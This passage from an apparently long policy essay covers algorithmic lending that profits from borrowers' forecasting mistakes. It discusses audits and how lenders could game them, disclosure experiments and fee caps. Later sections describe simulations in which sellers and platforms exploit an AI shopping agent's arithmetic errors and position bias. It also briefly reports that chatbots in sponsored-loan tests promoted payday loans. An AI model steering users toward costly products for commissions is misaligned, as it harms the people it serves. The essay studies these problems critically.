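Prediction lowers welfare if this quantity rises with *a*. In the overdraft example with one offer for everyone and a quarter of customers naive, each naive customer pays an unexpected $1. A 10% tax would lower that charge to 90 cents and a 20% tax to 80 cents, so *a* falls by $1 per 100 percentage points of tax. The quantity is 1 with no tax and 0.9 with a 10% tax. It rises with *a*, so prediction lowers welfare here, which matches the earlier calculation.

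Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no estimates of this response in any market. Even a good estimate would describe a whole market and would not show what any one lender's model had learned.

### How a lender could beat the tests

Once a lender knows how the audit works, it can try to improve its results without treating customers better. The unexpected-fee share is especially easy to lower because it is a ratio. Suppose the toy lender raised the first fee on Offer B from $15 to $30 and left the renewal fee at $15. Low-balance customers would expect to pay $30 but pay an average of $82.50. The share would fall from 78% to 64%, although every customer would pay $15 more. The auditor should therefore also report unexpected fees in dollars, which would stay at $52.50.

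A lender could also move the choice of which loan to show out of the audited model. The model might predict only default, while a separate system, or a manager comparing fee income, chooses the loan, so the audit has to cover the whole process that leads to an offer. The auditor could choose survey dates at random and keep the estimates of forecasting error secret, so that the lender could not adjust its offers to fit them.

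A lender could respond well to the audit by telling customers the likely total cost or by limiting renewals, either of which would lower its unexpected fees. Dropping the variables that best predict mistakes might not help, as the toy lender's bank balances showed.

### Who could run the audit?

Outsiders can do some of this without a lender's cooperation. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes how auditors commonly create simulated users or recruit real people, then study how the system responds to them. Simulated users could compare the offers on a loan comparison site. They are much less useful after that, because lenders usually check an applicant's identity and income, and simulated users have no expectations about their own future.

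Volunteers would be more useful because they could say what they expected to pay and later share their bank statements, which would be enough for a forecast survey. But they would not be a random sample of customers, and their records would not show the model's objective or the cheaper offers it had rejected.

A willing lender can provide much more. Allcott and colleagues had an agreement that let them publish without the Indiana lender's prior review, and regulatory approval to use the state's loan database. But a lender that expects a bad result is less likely to volunteer, and even a cooperative one may withhold the most important item, as the platform did with its risk score.

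The targeting test therefore probably needs a regulator with legal powers. When designing its payday price cap, the FCA used such powers to model eight firms' decisions across 16 million loans and to obtain credit records for 4.6 million people.

Even then, the data were hard to use. The FCA had asked eleven firms for detailed records and could not use three of them in its model. One firm's data lacked revenue figures for many loans, another's had inaccurate or incomplete dates, and the third seemed to lose money on nearly every loan, so the FCA could not work out how it chose its customers. Some firms had to resubmit their data up to four times.

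### Records a rule would have to require

The FCA's request is a good starting point for a record-keeping rule. It covered loan terms, revenue, direct costs, credit scores, rejected applications, the factors behind each decision and changes to the cutoffs. The FCA asked for the information lenders had when they made each decision, which stops an auditor from judging a model by facts that emerged later. The FCA did not ask what customers had expected to pay. A rule to detect learned exploitation would need to cover at least the following.

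| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The objective, training outcomes and selection criteria for each version of the model | To see which fees counted when the model made its decisions |
| The data, score and cutoff for every application, including rejections | To compare similar people who received different decisions |
| Every offer the system considered, showed or withheld | To find customers who could have had a cheaper loan |
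| One customer number that links renewals, top-ups and new loans | To count all the fees that follow from one decision to borrow |
| The date, type and amount of every fee, with losses and direct costs | To calculate profit and unexpected fees |
| Expected total cost, from a random sample of customers at acceptance | To measure forecasting errors |
| The design and results of every A/B test | To see whether the lender kept a version because it earned more from mistakes |

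The customer number matters because some lenders in the FCA's study recorded a refinanced loan as a new one. An auditor who accepted the toy lender's records in that form would see six loans that each cost $15, as the borrower expected, and would calculate an unexpected-fee share of zero.

Lenders would also have to keep the records for several years, because the harm in the UK payday study was clearest six to twelve months after the loan, and an auditor may need to compare several versions of a model. The cost would be easier to justify for large lenders. The FCA expected its own request for records to take firms a lot of work, so it asked only larger lenders for the full set. Small lenders could start with the objective review and a short forecast survey, and face the full audit only if those results looked bad.

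## Would disclosure, or an AI assistant working for the borrower, stop it?

Disclosure helps some borrowers, but the best-tested payday notices cut borrowing by only 11% to 13%. That is probably too little to change which loan a profit-seeking model would select. Showing each borrower a forecast of their total cost might do more, though nobody seems to have tested this. An AI assistant could make that forecast and act on it, but sellers can learn to exploit an assistant's mistakes too.

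### Three messages on an envelope

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) reports the main experiment on payday disclosure. A large US payday chain gave borrowers their cash in an envelope. In 2008, on randomly chosen days at 77 of the chain's shops in 11 states, the researchers replaced the usual envelope with one that carried a message. Of the 6,538 borrowers they approached, 1,441 took part.

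| Message | What the envelope showed | Change in the average amount borrowed per pay cycle |
|---|---|---|
| APR | 443% for a payday loan, 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage | −$38 (16%) |
| Dollar cost | Fees on $300 of $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card | −$55 (23%) |
| Renewals | How many times typical borrowers renew before they repay | −$28 (12%) |

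Borrowers who got the ordinary envelope took a loan in 54% of their pay cycles over roughly the next four months. The dollar message lowered that rate by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The other two messages had smaller effects on whether people borrowed at all, not reliably different from zero. The dollar message's effect grew from 3.5 points in the first pay cycle to 6.4 in the second, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to repay. A planner that helped borrowers find savings in their budget made no difference.

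The researchers saw only this lender's records, so they could not tell whether some borrowers had gone to a competitor. The dollar message had just as large an effect at shops with few or no competitors nearby, which makes such switching less likely, but those samples were small.

### Why the total matters more than the price

Showing the borrower in the opening example her $15 fee again, or its APR, would not have told her how many times she would pay it. Bertrand and Morse also reached 185 of their borrowers by phone and asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months. About 40% said they did not know. Of those who answered, about 30% were right, while most gave only the fee for a single pay cycle.

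The dollar message showed them the result of that multiplication. It had the largest effect, but the differences between the three messages were small enough to be due to chance. The renewals message came closest to correcting a forecasting error, and it had the smallest effect on the amount borrowed. One possible reason is that these customers had taken an average of nine loans in the previous year. If they resembled the regular borrowers in Indiana, they already knew they would borrow again but had never added up the cost. Information about renewals might matter more to first-time borrowers.

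A new borrower needs to know how much each possible length of borrowing would cost and how likely she is to borrow for that long. None of the envelopes gave both, and the message arrived with the cash, after she had signed.

### What happened when Texas required a notice

Since January 2012, Texas has required lenders to give customers one notice containing all three messages before every payday loan. It shows how fees build up over three months, compares APRs, and states that four in ten people renew at least five times. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, compared lending in Texas with lending in states whose rules had not changed. Loan volume in Texas fell by 13% over the first six months, or 12% in their published version (2022).

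Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on a blog about credit and bankruptcy, pointed out that the envelope experiment did not show how lenders would respond to a disclosure rule. They might raise prices or find a way round it. Wang and Burke found no change in prices and no wave of shop closures, which answers the objection, but only for the six months they studied.

The longer-term evidence is less encouraging. Total fees on payday and car title loans in Texas rose by 34% between 2012 and 2015, although the value of new loans fell by 9%, according to Texas Appleseed's *Payday and Auto Title Lending in Texas* (2023). The advocacy group attributes much of the increase to instalment loans, whose volume more than doubled. The notice did not prevent that shift, though it may have had nothing to do with it.

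The notice led some people not to borrow, but those who did borrow renewed about as often as before. If it had mainly deterred people who would have renewed without expecting to, the renewal rate should have fallen. It probably also deterred some people who would have repaid promptly, for whom the loan may have been a sensible choice.

### Overdraft alerts and defaults

Since the summer of 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent before they can charge overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and most debit card purchases. Without it, the bank usually declines transactions that would overdraw the account. The CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) compared fees in the six months before and after the change. Among customers with more than ten overdrafts and returned payments in the first half of 2010, fees fell by $453 for those who did not opt in and by $107 for those who did.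 The CFPB put the net saving from not opting in at $347, or 49%.

That figure may be too high, because people who expected to overdraw had more reason to opt in. About 45% of these heavy users opted in, compared with 11% of customers who had not overdrawn. But the saving is large enough that the rule probably had a real effect. That effect came mostly from the default, which protected even customers who threw the notice away unread. How banks presented the choice also seems to have mattered, since the share of new customers who opted in was nearly eight times as high at one bank as at another.

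In Britain, the FCA's *Message received* found that annual summaries of what customers had paid had no effect on overdraft charges, while signing up for text alerts or a banking app cut charges for unarranged overdrafts by 5% to 8%. But by early 2015 only 3% to 8% of customers had registered for any alert, according to a later FCA paper. The authorities then required large banks to enrol customers for alerts automatically.

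Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Sending out an SMS*, tested automatic enrolment in text alerts in field experiments at major UK banks. The texts arrived just before a charge, so customers had time to pay money in. Using data on 1.5 million customers, Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018) had earlier found a somewhat larger effect, of 21% to 25%.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Annual summary of charges (UK) | None found |
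| Alerts or an app that customers choose (UK) | 5% to 8% lower unarranged overdraft charges |
| Automatic text alerts (UK experiments) | 17% to 19% lower unarranged overdraft and unpaid item charges, 4% to 8% lower arranged overdraft charges |
| Dollar-cost envelope (US payday loans) | 11% lower chance of borrowing in a pay cycle |
| Texas payday notice | 12% to 13% lower loan volume |
| No card overdraft fees without consent (US) | Up to 49% lower fees for heavy users who stayed out |

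These studies measured different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the alerts worked much better than the annual summaries, probably because they arrived while the customer could still avoid the charge. With an alert, she also doesn't have to predict her balance.

Even so, alerts saved customers less than half of what they could have saved. Before the experiments, customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using savings or cheaper credit they already had. Alerts would probably help payday borrowers less, because they often know the due date but don't have the money.

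### Notices that an algorithm set the price

A newer kind of rule requires firms to tell customers how they set a price. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that set a price using a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law exempts insurers, as well as financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy rules, so it doesn't cover most lenders. The EU's notice for personalised credit offers covers lenders, but it is no more informative than New York's.

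A shopper who sees the New York notice can look for the same product elsewhere or check what a friend would pay, but she can't tell whether the algorithm raised or lowered her price, or which data it used. If she suspects a violation, she can complain to the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. The attorney general must first give the business a chance to fix the problem, and can then seek up to $1,000 per violation, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026). In January 2026 the attorney general's office wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart questioning whether its notices were clear enough, as Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* reports.

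Even without the exemption, the toy lender might not have to display the notice, because everyone who gets Offer B pays the same $15 fee and the model uses personal data only to decide who sees B instead of A. If the lender displayed the notice anyway, a naive borrower would still expect to pay $15. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would go further and prohibit "surveillance pricing" altogether. It was still in committee in June 2026.

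### A personal cost forecast

A more useful notice would give each applicant a forecast of her own total cost, taken from the model that chose her offer. Before accepting Offer B, a low-balance applicant at the toy lender would learn that 30 of every 100 customers like her paid $15 in fees and 70 paid $90, and that Offer A costs $30. For a steady-balance applicant, the notice would say that 80 paid $15 and 20 paid $90. The lender would already have these numbers, or something like them, because it needs them to predict its profit.

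Suppose this forecast worked about as well as the dollar message and put off 11 of every 100 low-balance applicants, and that all 11 were naive. The lender would lose the $70 it earns from each of them, so its average profit on B would fall from $53.50 to $45.80 per applicant. That is still more than the $30 it earns on A, so its model would still choose B. The model would switch to A only if the forecast put off about 34 of every 100 applicants, or nearly half of the naive ones. A forecast that strong would also protect those who ignored it, because they would then get A.

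A lender could understate the forecast. A regulator could deter this by comparing the average forecast with the average fees borrowers later paid, and making the lender refund the shortfall. If the toy lender forecast an average of $40 for its low-balance customers, who pay $67.50, it would owe them $27.50 each.

It would be harder to stop a model from learning who ignores forecasts. Once the lender retrained its model on applicants who had seen forecasts, the model could direct B towards the kinds of people who accept it anyway and then renew. If every forecast was accurate, no refund would be due, and a regulator would need the targeting test to find the problem.

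Borrowers already receive more paperwork than they read, so they could miss another figure. The full Texas notice did not clearly work better than a single message on an envelope, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The forecast would therefore work best as one line beside the amount borrowed, replacing some other disclosure. Experienced borrowers would lose little by seeing it, since many of them already expect what it would show.

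Firms would also resist a notice that reduces their sales. A lender that volunteered the forecast would face the "curse of debiasing", in which customers who learn to avoid a mistake become less profitable to the firm that taught them. Requiring every lender to disclose the forecast would remove the advantage of staying silent. Staff could still play the forecast down at the counter, as some banks may have done with the overdraft notice.

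### An assistant that chooses for the borrower

An AI assistant with access to a borrower's bank account could forecast her costs without a lender's help and compare several lenders at once. Consumer agents can now make purchases through accounts their users connect, so an assistant could also repay a loan on the due date or move savings to prevent an overdraft. This might save borrowers some of the money that alerts don't, but it also carries risks, as Hello Digit's customers found.

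An assistant would also change sellers' incentives. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied this in a simulated subscription market with two sellers. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and one of three ways to describe its fees: directly, with the clauses in a different order, or in a way that required the buyer to convert units. The wording never changed what the customer owed. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which could choose either seller or neither.

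Ning tested the model unaided, then with a calculator but leaving it to write the sums, and then with the correct total payment for each contract. Each version made 7,776 choices across 48 scenarios. Ning then found the combinations of price and description that neither seller would want to abandon, and calculated the buyer's average gain in the worst of these outcomes. The gain is the value of the service minus its price and a small charge for computing.

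| Buyer | Chose the best option | Average gain once sellers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, brief reasoning | 33% | −31.0 |
| Unaided, longer reasoning | 58% | −1.1 |
| With a calculator | 84% | 32.9 |
| With correct totals | 69% | 53.1 |

The calculator led to better choices than correct totals did when every price and description was equally common, but correct totals left the buyer better off after sellers had adapted. Sellers did best by adding a markup of 4 and reordering their fee clauses when the buyer had the calculator, and by adding no markup when it had correct totals. The calculator's arithmetic was always right, but the model sometimes entered the wrong calculation. In one case the true payments were 166.8 and 288, but the model left out some charges and got 129 and 162. It chose the second contract and gained 60, when the first would have gained it 121.2.

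The ranking is uncertain. When Ning repeated the analysis on resampled scenarios, the advantage of correct totals ranged from −13 to 34. Ning calculated the sellers' responses rather than observing them, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in its sums. Ning also proves that sellers would gain nothing from complexity if the buyer always computed the payments correctly and chose the best value.

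The result supports requiring lenders to give assistants a verified total instead of leaving them to work it out from the contract. But Ning's buyer knew exactly how much of the service it would use. A borrower's total depends on how often she renews, so an assistant that correctly calculates the cost of every schedule could still mispredict which one she will follow.

### Platforms that learn an assistant's weaknesses

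In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) modelled a shopping platform with six sellers and an AI agent that buys for consumers. The platform learned by trial and error how to rank products, including how much weight to give sellers' payments. The sellers learned how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. Neither the platform nor the sellers had information about the agent's preference for products near the top of the list, products with badges and certain kinds of wording. Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds each and measured consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

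| Who learned | Change in consumers' gain |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers' tactics helped consumers when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers had more money to spend on the tactics. They harmed consumers when the platform ranked entirely by payment. Affonso calls the combined result collusion, although the platform and sellers never communicated or agreed. This result resembles learned exploitation, except that the weaknesses belong to the customer's agent.

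The size of the harm depends heavily on Affonso's assumptions. The agent was a formula, not a language model, and it gave far more weight to a product's ranking than to its quality and price. Affonso based this on tests in which models such as Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time, but newer models may be less biased. With an unbiased agent, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost disappeared. With the biased agent, consumers who overrode half of its choices still lost 15.1%.

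If a loan comparison site ranks offers by commission, an assistant that favours the top of the list could steer the borrower towards the lenders that earn the most from renewals. She could avoid some of this steering by using an assistant that collects offers directly from lenders and ignores the order in which they are listed.

### Who pays the assistant?

An assistant that earns commissions from lenders has much the same incentive as the comparison site, and most of the chatbots in the sponsored-loan tests promoted payday loans.

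If the borrower pays for the assistant herself, that conflict goes away, but people who are short of $100 before payday are unlikely to buy a subscription. If they did, it could cost more than it saved them. A firm that sells subscriptions also profits from customers who forget to cancel. An employer, a charity or a public agency could pay instead, and would have less reason to favour an expensive loan.

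Affonso suggests preventing a company from running a marketplace, setting its rankings and controlling an affiliated shopping agent all at once. For credit, a simpler start would be to make companies disclose their assistants' commissions to regulators and to test whether recommendations change when commissions do. These measures would not help a borrower who tells a perfectly loyal assistant to renew her loan because she is sure she will repay it next time.

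### Fee caps where information fails

Limits on the loan itself work even if nobody reads a notice. When Texas introduced its notice, Austin and Dallas also capped payday loans at 20% of monthly income and required borrowers to repay a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Wang and Burke found that loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, but only after the cities began enforcing the rules some months later. Texas Appleseed (2023) reported that borrowers in cities with these rules paid lower fees and could still get loans. Texas has no cap on fees, which averaged $20 per $100 borrowed in Wang and Burke's data, compared with $11 in the other states.

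A cap on total fees, like a limit on renewals, would change the toy lender's choice. If the fees on a $100 loan could not exceed $50, Offer B would earn $25.50 from the average low-balance customer, and the model would select Offer A. Anyone who repaid Offer B on time would still pay the same price.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on its level. Some US laws cap the APR at 36%, which would let a lender charge only $1.38 on a two-week loan of $100. Bertrand and Morse note that this does not cover payday lenders' default losses, so such a cap amounts to a ban. In the Indiana study, simulated bans left borrowers worse off. Wang and Burke cite research in which bans led people to overdraw more or turn to other expensive credit, and cases in which firms offset a price ceiling by raising other charges.

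Bank customers seem to recognise the trade-off. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Statement On New CFPB Research Examining Overdraft Fees* reports that 62% of consumers would reconsider their support for limits on overdraft costs if the limits reduced access. The association represents banks that earn these fees, but the concern about access is reasonable. However, Money reports that the households that benefited from banks' softer overdraft terms, which were mostly higher-income, also relied less on payday loans and similar credit.

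Even the $50 cap could leave some people without loans. Suppose the toy lender spent $28 per customer on staff and premises, and could not offer A. After the cap, it would earn only $25.50 from each low-balance customer to cover that $28, so it would stop lending to that group. The naive borrowers would avoid $90 in fees, but the 30 in every 100 who repay on time would lose a loan that cost them $15.
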